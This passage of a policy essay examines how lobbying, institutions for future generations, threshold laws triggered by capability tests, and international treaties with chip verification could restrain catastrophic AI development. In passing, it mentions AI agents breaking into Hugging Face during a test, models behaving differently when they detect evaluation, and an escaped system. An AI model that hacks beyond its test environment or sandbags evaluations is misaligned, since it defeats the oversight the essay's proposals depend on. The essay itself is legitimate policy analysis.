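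Voters seem to have the most influence when politicians must take a public position on a visible issue. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an open attempt by the AI companies' allies to block state AI laws. But companies can still win on details that few people follow, as when technology leaders reportedly got Trump to weaken his order on testing models. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper found a similar pattern in fights over company takeovers, and argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses usually win when the public isn't paying attention.

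This is bad for work on catastrophic risk, because much of that work consists of details. Voters can easily tell whether their town has a data centre, but hardly any will find out whether a safety test covers biological weapons as well as hacking.

### Lobbying in Brussels

The fight over the EU's AI Act shows what companies can do to influence laws where they can't use super PACs. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In 2022, OpenAI told officials that its general-purpose models were not "high-risk" in themselves. If accepted, that view would have spared it the law's strictest duties.

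The most effective lobbying came through national governments. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models behind chatbots and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. France hoped that Mistral, a young company in Paris, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers. A small company with little money could have great influence because the president wanted it to succeed.

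The three governments failed to keep the rules voluntary. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the final law included them, though with lighter duties for many open models. In early 2024, soon after negotiators settled the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of parliament complained that Mistral had made arguments to them about European independence when it was about to partner with a large American company.

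In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission publicly refused within days, but four months later it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses. Missing technical standards were a real reason to postpone them, but a delay also attracts much less public attention than a vote to repeal the law.

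## Which domestic institutions could make leaders look further ahead?

Unlike companies, most voters don't keep track of the details of safety rules, so a leader who wants to protect people twenty years from now has few allies. Several institutions might provide allies or remove certain decisions from the leader's control. John and MacAskill propose four such institutions and think governments could adopt all but the most radical one right away.

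### Four proposals

The most modest option is a research body inside government, which would study long-term trends and publish the likely effects of each policy. Leaders could no longer claim ignorance, and their opponents could quote the reports at the next election. The US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. It produced 750 studies, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion, but Congress still closed it. John and MacAskill suggest that a new body might have the power to make legislators read its reports and reply to them.

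Another proposal would require a posterity impact statement for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two-to-four-year horizon. The bill's sponsors would have to research and publish those effects, which would embarrass anyone proposing something harmful. In a stricter version, they would also have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. If the insurance fund earned 3% a year, the premium for $10 billion of harm in thirty years would be about $4 billion today, enough for a leader to notice. The length of the forecast also matters. A British bill introduced by Lord Bird would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead, but John points out in *Representing future generations* that politicians could still push costs past the end of that period.

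A futures assembly would consist of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen at random and paid about as much as legislators. They would serve for around two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. They would not have to win elections or please donors. The government could reject their advice, but it would then be rejecting the considered opinion of a representative sample of the public.

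The radical proposal is an upper house for future generations, also chosen mostly by lot, whose consent every law would need. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. The members sitting at that time might judge this, knowing that their own successors would judge them in turn. John and MacAskill call this speculative. A future house also couldn't easily tell which catastrophes an earlier one had prevented, which is the same problem voters have with levees. And it couldn't penalize members for decisions that had led to human extinction.

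### Would officials just pursue their own interests?

In 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel criticised these proposals for neglecting public choice, the branch of economics that assumes officials look after their own interests as everyone else does. Riedel asked what would stop vested interests from capturing the research bodies. Telling an assembly to serve future citizens might achieve little if nobody rewarded its members for doing so. People who disliked a project for present-day reasons could use impact statements to delay it, as they already use environmental reviews.

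John replied that professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and that frequent rotation would make them harder to capture. This only partly solves the problem, since an association of AI researchers would include many people who work for AI companies or hope to. John conceded that an assembly has no strong mechanism for making its members care more about the future. Its purpose is to remove the elections, donors and party loyalties that stop politicians from acting on the concern most people already have.

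John added that assembly members will live for decades, so even selfish ones should look further ahead than politicians do. Another reader objected that this gives them reason to care about their own old age, but not about anyone born later. That objection is serious for problems like nuclear waste, but it matters less for transformative AI, which could harm the members themselves.

John found the objection about impact statements the hardest to answer. An independent body, rather than politicians, could write the statements, but he was still unsure how to stop people from using them for obstruction.

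### What the existing bodies could block

Several countries have appointed someone to speak for future generations. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) counts 19 such bodies connected with parliaments, 15 of them still active. The four best-known examples, one of which falls outside that count, had very different powers.

| Body | Strongest power | Could it stop a decision? | What became of it |
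|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, from 1993 | Replying to a government report on the future | No | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations, from 2001 | Demanding time to write an opinion on a bill | It could delay one | Abolished in 2006 |
| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations, from 2007 | Powers comparable to the Israeli commissioner's | It could obstruct one | Demoted to a deputy ombudsman in 2011 |
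| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, under a 2015 law | Formally reviewing a public body | No | Still in office |

Finland's committee consists of members of parliament and takes no part in routine lawmaking. Once each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on long-term issues and the committee responds. Averchenkova and colleagues credit the committee with stimulating debate about the long-term effects of policy. It is difficult to identify a decision the committee has changed, which may be one reason no government has abolished it.

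The Israeli commissioner, a former judge named Shlomo Shoham, could ask for information and comment on bills about almost anything except foreign policy. His most important power was the right to enough time to prepare an opinion. A delay near the end of a parliamentary session can kill a bill. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports that the World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, argued that this amounted to an informal veto. Shoham wrote that he rarely used the power, and only behind the scenes, because using it risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". The parliament abolished the post after one term. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) reports that members complained about the cost and about interference in their work. One objected that the commission had gone beyond providing facts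 and begun to decide "morally what is good and what is bad".

John and MacAskill infer from Israel and Hungary that bodies with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government, so reformers should start with weaker ones. But the Hungarian case can also be explained by the government itself, which had a two-thirds majority and was weakening many other checks on its power, including the constitutional court, when it demoted the commissioner. Its new constitution mentioned future generations, but this didn't require it to give anything up. Weaker bodies don't always survive either. Argentina and Brazil closed their parliamentary committees for the future when majorities or sponsors changed, and the Office of Technology Assessment was closed even though it could only advise.

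Wales has a commissioner for future generations who serves for seven years, longer than a parliamentary term, and can review how well a public body is protecting future generations. According to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), this is the commissioner's strongest power, and the first commissioner used it twice. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, and must explain publicly if they don't. The commissioner can't veto a decision or take anyone to court over it.

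The most famous success came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. The commissioner had argued that the road was incompatible with the law and that better public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. The first minister said the law had been instrumental in the decision, but he had also cited the cost, so the government might have cancelled the road even without a commissioner.

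Everyday decisions have changed less. In March 2026 a committee with members from four parties concluded that the law was falling short of its ambitions, and its chair said that public bodies were "still reaching for short-term fixes" (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026). The health service had cut money for prevention, which the commissioner called "an act of collective self-sabotage" in a 2025 report (BBC, *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). Healy and Malhotra found the same neglect of prevention in American disaster spending, but in Wales it happened even though public bodies have a legal duty to think about prevention.

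The committee wants to give the law "real teeth", but Gregory and Maheshwari object to going too far. They argue that if expert panels had vetoes and voters could never abolish the panels, this would be incompatible with democracy. That would be so even if the panels claimed to represent trillions of future people, since those people can't be asked whether they approve of their representatives.

A power to delay bills answers part of this objection because voters still make the final decision. Averchenkova and colleagues describe a proposal to let a third of legislators postpone a bill until the next election if they fear its effects on the future. No parliament has tried this on such a scale, and an ordinary opposition party would be tempted to delay every bill it disliked by claiming that it would seriously harm future generations.

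### Do randomly chosen citizens look further ahead?

No government had created a permanent futures assembly when John and MacAskill proposed one, but temporary citizens' assemblies have discussed long-term questions. In 2017 Ireland's assembly considered climate change, and 80% of its members said they would pay higher taxes on activities that produce a lot of carbon. The assembly also voted to tax emissions from farming. The government later scheduled yearly increases in the carbon tax up to 2030, but it did not tax farming emissions. The assembly seems to have made it safer for politicians to do something unpopular, as long as no powerful group was determined to stop them.

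France's climate convention of 150 citizens was less bold about taxes. It met soon after the "yellow vest" protests against higher fuel taxes and decided not to propose raising the carbon tax. It recommended many other measures, and President Macron promised to pass nearly all of them on unfiltered, but his government then weakened or dropped a large number. The members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. John and MacAskill say that ignoring an assembly damages a government's reputation, but Macron won re-election the next year.

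These cases don't show whether the members had become more far-sighted or had just learned more about the climate. An experiment in Japan separates the two better. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and co-authors asked groups of three people to choose between taking a larger sum of money and leaving less for the next group, or taking a smaller sum and leaving more. Only 28% of ordinary groups left more, compared with 60% of groups in which one member had the job of speaking for the later groups.

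This is some evidence against Riedel's doubt, since assigning people the role changed what the groups chose, even with no reward for doing it well. But the sums were small, and no lobbyists were trying to influence the participants, as they would quickly do with a permanent assembly that had a say over AI.

### Taking the decision away from the leader

Advisers leave the final decision with the leader. Many governments have gone further on interest rates by letting a central bank set them.

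Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the reason in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government may sincerely promise low inflation and later find that it would gain by breaking the promise, because unexpected inflation can raise employment for a while. They called this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan today is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

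In a simple version with invented numbers, *π* is the inflation rate and *e* is the rate people expected, both in per cent. The government's political score is

4 × (*π* − *e*) − *π*² ÷ 2.

In this model, the government's score rises when inflation is higher than people expected and falls with inflation itself. Whatever people expect, its score is highest when inflation is 4%. If they expected zero, it would score 8. But workers and companies can work this out, so they expect 4% and set wages and prices accordingly. Inflation of 4% then surprises no one, and the government scores −8. It would have scored 0 if it had been unable to choose anything but zero inflation. The government therefore does better by giving the decision to someone who doesn't want to surprise people.

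In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Independence wasn't associated with slower growth or higher unemployment. The economist Adam Posen objected that independence might not cause low inflation, because countries where banks and savers have a lot of political power may have both.

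Turkey provides more direct evidence. President Erdoğan wanted lower interest rates and dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut rates while prices were rising, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Expensive energy was pushing up prices everywhere, but inflation in the euro area was under 11%.

The US Federal Reserve has recently come under similar pressure. In April 2025 Trump called its chairman, Jerome Powell, "a major loser" for not cutting rates. American shares fell by more than 2% that day, and the next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. In August he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. Courts let her stay while she fought the dismissal. In January 2026 Powell revealed that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about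 building repairs, and called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates. A Republican senator, Thom Tillis, promised to oppose new appointments to the Fed until the matter was settled. The Fed had cut rates three times in late 2025, but by much less than Trump wanted.

Legal protection slowed Trump's attack on the Fed, and so did investors, who could punish such an attack within hours. This supports Posen's view that independence needs powerful supporters. An independent AI regulator would have few, and shares in AI companies might well rise if a president dismissed the regulator's head.

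AI is also less suited to delegation than monetary policy. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, most people agree that it should be low, and a central bank that sets the wrong interest rate can correct it. No such number exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and people who care about humanity disagree about how much of that risk to accept. Asking officials to decide how fast to build AI would present a political choice as a technical one. They could more reasonably decide a narrower question, such as whether a particular model has passed a particular test.

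### A law that takes effect by itself

A leader can easily promise to restrain AI while the danger is distant, but the promise will be hard to keep, a problem much like the one Kydland and Prescott described. By the time a dangerous model exists, a company has spent billions on it, a rival country is close behind and an election may be near. Companies can foresee this, so they have little reason to prepare for the restraint.

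Suppose instead a legislature passes a law in advance. Examiners keep a secret set of 100 cyberattack tasks and a similar set on making biological weapons. If a model completes at least half of either set without human help, its developer immediately needs a licence to keep using it or train a more capable one. The rule has to cover use inside the company, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test rather than after a release.

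At present, a company can go ahead unless a leader starts a fight to stop it. Under the law, the restriction would stay in place if the leader did nothing, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to act openly. The law would also be easier to pass than an immediate restriction. Its costs would fall later, on a company legislators couldn't yet identify, so their short-termism would help. This might get the law past organised opponents, which is one of the conditions Jacobs considers necessary for long-term investment.

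**Who should run the test?** The developer knows the model best but has a strong reason to want a low score, and it could get one by chance. If a model can really do 55% of such tasks, its score on 100 of them will fall below 50 about one time in seven. If the company could take the test five times and report only the lowest score, it would have about an even chance of escaping the law. The examiners should run the tests themselves and count every attempt. They would also need the best available tools, because a model that fails with poor software may succeed with better software a month later. Some models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level allows for some of these errors.

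American banking law shows how much a rule that requires action depends on the measurement that triggers it. In the 1980s regulators let many failing savings banks stay open, which made the eventual losses larger. A 1991 law took away much of their discretion. Once a bank's capital falls below 2% of its assets, regulators normally have to close it or take similar action within 90 days. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that this system hadn't prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks' reported capital often fell only after they were in serious trouble, and a test of AI could likewise detect danger too late.

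Someone must be able to suspend the law, since the test could be wrong or a model might be needed to defend against an attack. If the president could suspend it alone and Congress had to pass a new law to end the suspension, the president could veto that law, and opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. It would be safer for a suspension to expire after 30 days unless both houses voted to extend it. A majority could still repeal the whole law. In 1985, Congress ordered automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded a series of falling targets, but when meeting the targets became painful, it postponed them in 1987 and abandoned them in 1990.

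**What does a leader risk by overriding it?** Suppose lifting the restriction would gain a president 2 points of support, from grateful donors and from voters who want to beat China, but would lose 10 points if the public noticed and disapproved. The president would lift it whenever the chance of that backlash was below 20%. The chance might be 5% if the president could quietly phone an agency, but much higher if the president had to sign and publish an order with the test results attached, and Congress voted a month later.

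Even the 10 points may be optimistic, given how few Americans vote on catastrophic risk. The law would work better if an override also took time and required the president's allies to endorse it publicly. It would be weakest when a rival country seemed about to win an AI race, because the president could then present the override as patriotic.

### How independent are the AI security institutes?

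The institutes that Britain and the United States set up around the time of the Bletchley summit are the obvious candidates to run the tests. Both have attracted serious researchers. In 2024 the American institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making models do what people intend.

The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. In June 2025 the secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Its new duties included opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its staff can still do honest tests, but it would be awkward for them to announce that an American company's best model was too dangerous to use. The federal scheme for reviewing new models, which Trump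 ordered in June 2026, is voluntary and its details are secret, so a president could ignore an alarming result without the public finding out.

Britain's institute is part of the government's technology department and has tested many leading models, but has relied on companies agreeing to give it access. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to make it more independent and to put companies' voluntary commitments into law, but the government repeatedly postponed the bill. The European Union's AI Office can legally demand access, but it belongs to the European Commission, whose members also have to worry about American tariffs.

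By comparison, governors of the Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years, the Fed pays for itself, and it doesn't need the president's permission to change interest rates. None of the AI bodies has all these protections. The first improvement should probably be to give them the right to publish test results without a minister's approval. This would cost little and make every later override more visible.

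Congress might not be able to give the leaders of an American AI regulator the Fed's protection against being fired by the president. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members he had fired from two other independent agencies out of their jobs while they challenged their dismissals. It said the Fed was different because it was a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own history. A new AI agency would look much more like those two agencies than like the Fed.

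Independence also carries risks. Examiners who answered to nobody might favour a future employer, and an agency with privileged access to the strongest models would need the safeguards that Davidson and co-authors propose against AI-assisted seizures of power.

### The case for leaving it to companies

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues against responding to AI's dangers by giving governments more control. He expects governments to mostly ignore the risk of a catastrophe, because they don't consider anything beyond their borders or their leaders' terms in office. They also have reasons to make AI more dangerous, since they want it for weapons, policing and propaganda. He points to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power stations but built thousands of bombs.

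He also warns that good laws can come to serve bad purposes. In 1970, American environmentalists won a law that requires reviews of federal projects. Some oil and gas projects are now exempt from its full reviews, while the rules delay solar and wind farms. Licences for AI models could similarly protect large companies that can afford the paperwork.

A reader asked why anyone would trust companies instead, when they care only about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok replied that companies are better than governments at accounting for later costs, because an asset's price reflects its future earnings. Unlike a politician about to leave office, a farmer about to retire has a farm to sell, and it would sell for less if the farmer exhausted the soil in the last season.

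The farmer example shows a real advantage of ownership, but it works because the farmer owns the soil, and an AI company doesn't own the world it puts at risk. If a company worth $1 trillion caused the $100 trillion catastrophe from the earlier example of a safety rule, its shareholders could lose only the $1 trillion their shares are worth. A shortcut that raises the chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point therefore carries an expected loss of $10 billion for them and $1 trillion for the world. They would gain from any such shortcut worth more than $10 billion to the company.

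Share prices also depend little on the distant future. If investors want a return of 10% a year, a dollar of profit in fifty years is worth less than one cent to them today. Investors also can't profit from correctly predicting human extinction, so even a perfect stock market would be a poor guide to that risk.

Competition weakens the argument further, because a company that holds back may lose its customers without making the world much safer. Because of this competition, some politicians want to remove safety rules so that their own country's companies can win. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a race without guardrails "breeds shared danger" instead of security.

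Tabarrok's argument about what governments do with their own AI is stronger. A licensing law that exempted the army would not cover some of the most dangerous uses. So the threshold law should apply to government projects too, although generals would resist this and secrecy would make the law harder to enforce.

His warning about captured regulation also divided people who take the danger seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that regulation often misfires but that the world would be in even more danger without it. Richard Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI, thought supporters of regulation had written too little about how it could backfire, for example if governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo agreed that it wasn't worth demanding more regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal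 systems could do and to publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe. This rule would be harder to turn into a barrier against competitors than a licence would, and it would give outsiders some of the information a threshold law needs.

Anthropic has since given an example of what a company will do voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

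No law required any of this, and delays are expensive for a company racing its competitors, so it is better evidence of sincerity than most declarations governments have signed. It also shows that company executives can sometimes plan beyond the next quarter. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit. OpenAI's for-profit arm has had the same legal form since October 2025, so its directors could also choose to wait.

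Anthropic's training delay had little effect on the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waited. The company continued smaller-scale research, and the delay didn't bind other developers. Anthropic also decided for itself what needed fixing and when it could resume training. A threshold law would give those decisions to outside examiners and apply them to every developer in the country, which should appeal to any company that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken.

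## Which international agreements could make restraint pay for each leader?

A country that slows down alone gains little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that an American pause might give the world about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The gap has narrowed since then. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% early in the year (cited in China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Asked about pausing dangerous AI work, Vice President Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

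An agreement could remove that excuse, but no world government exists to enforce one.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no third party can enforce. Countries keep such a treaty only if they gain more from keeping it than from leaving or cheating. He concluded that when many countries share a problem, these treaties can do little to improve on what each country would do alone.

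A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country $5 billion and brings every country, including that one, $2 billion of benefits. No country would cut alone. If three countries cut together, each gains 3 × 2 − 5 = $1 billion. If one then left, the other two would lose $1 billion each by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its gain too. All three therefore stay. But a fourth country, and any others like it, would stay out, because it already gets $6 billion from the three countries' cuts without paying anything and would get only $3 billion by joining.

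A minimum participation rule can help. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten countries ratify it, each gets $15 billion by ratifying and nothing by refusing. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice show in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* that countries tempted to free ride may still choose to adopt such a rule. But if one country quits once the treaty is in force, the other nine still gain $13 billion each by carrying on, so the quitter has little reason to expect them to stop.

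Agreement is easier for AI in one way, because few countries build the leading models. Suppose restraint costs the United States and China $5 billion each, and each country's restraint is worth $3 billion to each of them. If both hold back, each gains $1 billion, but a country that held back alone would lose $2 billion. Each therefore knows that if it quit, the other would too. But Scher and colleagues expect that another country would catch up within a couple of years, so a two-country pact would have to expand, and free riding gets easier as more countries join.

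Trade penalties are another tool. In 2002 the United States put illegal tariffs on imported steel. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on goods including Florida citrus, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida might be decisive. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began. Barrett uses this case to explain what was wrong with the Kyoto Protocol. Under Kyoto, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it also had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand a looser one and escape the penalty. The European threat worked because the European Union, not the United States, would carry it out, and because it would hurt voters Bush needed.

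The obvious penalty for breaking an AI treaty is to cut off the supply of chips, which might deter a small country. America already withholds many of the chips it could threaten to cut off from China, but it could offer to relax these controls as a reward for compliance. So far it has refused to discuss them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American negotiators kept the controls out of the September talks.

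### What it takes to deter a cheat

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a leader whose rival holds back gains 1 point by racing. If the rival catches cheats with probability *d*, and getting caught costs *L* points, restraint pays at least as well when

*d* × *L* ≥ 1.

In that game, the penalty for cheating has to be at least 2 points if the chance of detection is 50%, and at least 10 if the chance is 10%. Each side would lose 2 points by falling back into a race, so if inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, the collapse of the agreement would be just enough to deter cheating by itself.

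False accusations make deterrence harder because they reduce the benefit of honesty. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *L* ≥ 1. At 50% detection, a 10% chance of a false accusation raises the penalty needed from 2 to 2.5.

Penalties also deter leaders less when they may leave office before cheating is discovered. Suppose discovery takes three years, and the leader has an even chance of having left by then. A penalty that falls on whoever is in office would then deter the leader half as much, so it would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. And a country that built a superintelligence it could control before anyone noticed might be too powerful to punish at all. Inspectors therefore have to find violations early enough for a penalty to work.

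### Winning at home as well as abroad

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. They face foreign leaders at one table and, at the other, the legislators, officials and interest groups at home who must accept any deal before a leader can carry it out. A leader's win-set is the set of deals that these domestic groups would accept, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the two sides' win-sets didn't overlap on inspections, so the negotiators reached agreement only by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

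Having little room to compromise can help a leader in negotiations. President Carter, for example, warned Panama's leader that more American concessions over the Panama Canal would endanger the treaty in the Senate. But if both leaders' people would really reject a compromise, they can't reach a deal.

Putnam distinguishes a leader who breaks a promise from one who can't get it approved at home. He calls the second problem involuntary defection, and it isn't confined to democracies. Japan's armed forces, for example, had a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. Xi Jinping can open a military data centre to foreigners without a vote, but only if the army lets them in. An American president can avoid a Senate vote, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but the next president can withdraw from the deal.

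Foreign pressure can also help a leader at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to spend more to stimulate the economy, and Carter agreed to lift price controls on American oil. Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus but pretended to resist it, because he probably could not have passed it without foreign demands. Putnam thinks the bargain was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already wanted what the other countries were asking for. Supporters of AI safety in Washington and Beijing could likewise use an offer from the other government to win arguments in their own.

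Hawkish leaders may find it easier than dovish ones to win support for such a deal. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) argues that dovish presidents can overcome this disadvantage if well-informed legislators endorse the treaty, but they have to give those legislators something in return. Kennedy made similar concessions to his generals to get the test ban. A president who won support for an AI treaty by increasing the military AI budget might defeat much of the treaty's purpose.

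### What inspectors can find in 2026

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement rely on chips, because advanced models need thousands of them and few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory these chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

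Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. But Epoch AI didn't know where most of the chips with known owners were, because the data centres it had located held only 15% of the total.

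Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. The table gives size in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. The last column shows how long each facility would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for training a model. The calculation assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips (H100s) | Power | What a satellite could see | Days to reach the limit |
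|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers, unusual on so small a building | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 289 |

A facility too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break this limit within a month. A higher limit would be easier to police. Even 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations in California's law.

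The figure of 10,000 chips comes from one public study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, especially with help from informers. But Koopmanschap and Barten considered facilities that nobody had tried to hide. They can't rule out that a government could hide a data centre with as many as 100,000 chips, though this would be difficult.

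Inspectors also need to confirm that declared chips are where their owner says. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares several ways to check. Visits are well established but invasive. A newer, less intrusive method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

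Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says these tools must advance beyond prototypes before they could withstand a government determined to fool them. If the tools failed, each country could switch off its chips while its rival's inspectors watched. That would be reliable, but both countries would lose the income from models they could have used safely.

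### What nobody can check yet

Barnett says that verifying a model's deletion is an unsolved problem. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. A government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one, so a few chips might be enough to run a hidden copy.

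Developers may also learn to spread a training run across many small sites. Even if they don't, better methods will reduce the number of chips they need. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 in about four years at the slowest rate, or in little more than a year at the fastest.

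For that reason, some proposals also restrict research. This is easier to verify because few people can do the research, and inspectors could interview them and look for forbidden methods in declared training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on monitored chips can't rule out research in a secret data centre. If AI systems take over the research, there will also be fewer people to interview.

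Parties to an agreement could probably detect a very large training run today, but they would be less likely to detect smaller runs and unlikely to detect copied models. Barnett argues for tracking chips now, before anyone decides whether a halt is necessary, because nobody will be able to tell when it has become too late.

### Six proposals

| Proposal | Who would gain | Who could block it | What would reveal cheating |
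|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments | Companies that hide accidents | Damage abroad that came without a warning |
| Shared testing standards | Anyone a rival's accident could hurt | Security officials who fear leaks | Very little, unless outsiders can repeat the tests |
| Inspection agency | Countries that want limits but distrust rivals | Armies, legislatures and owners of data centres | Visits, chip records and satellites |
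| Joint laboratory | Countries that expect to lose a race | The leading companies and their governments | Any large training run elsewhere |
| Treaty to halt work towards superintelligence | Everyone, if the danger is great enough | Either great power, and investors | Chip tracking, interviews and whistleblowers |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries that are behind | Nobody, since it needs no treaty | Mostly spying |

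**An incident channel** is the least demanding of these, and the United States and China have already agreed to one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested at an October event that they begin with "selective sharing" of limited facts, some of them already public. The accidents most likely to start a conflict are those that cross the border, and the victim would notice those anyway, though a government can still keep quiet about other embarrassing accidents that its counterpart may never find out about. After a cross-border accident, the country responsible has a selfish reason to explain quickly, so the channel needs no penalty, but it doesn't stop anyone from racing.

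**Shared testing standards** could make the race somewhat safer. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same event, thought the two countries could compare ways to test for loss of control, and to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Security officials have good reason to keep some tests secret, since sharing them could give a competitor valuable knowledge. They have little reason to withhold better ways to confine a model, because a Chinese system that escaped could harm Americans too. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the audience that arms control is the wrong framework for now. He prefers standards and guidelines because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate.

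**An inspection agency** would be a much larger step. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Great powers may refuse to let foreigners into military data centres. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but someone who checks a training run might learn the methods behind it. Engineers are working on ways to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. If they succeed, this objection will be much weaker.

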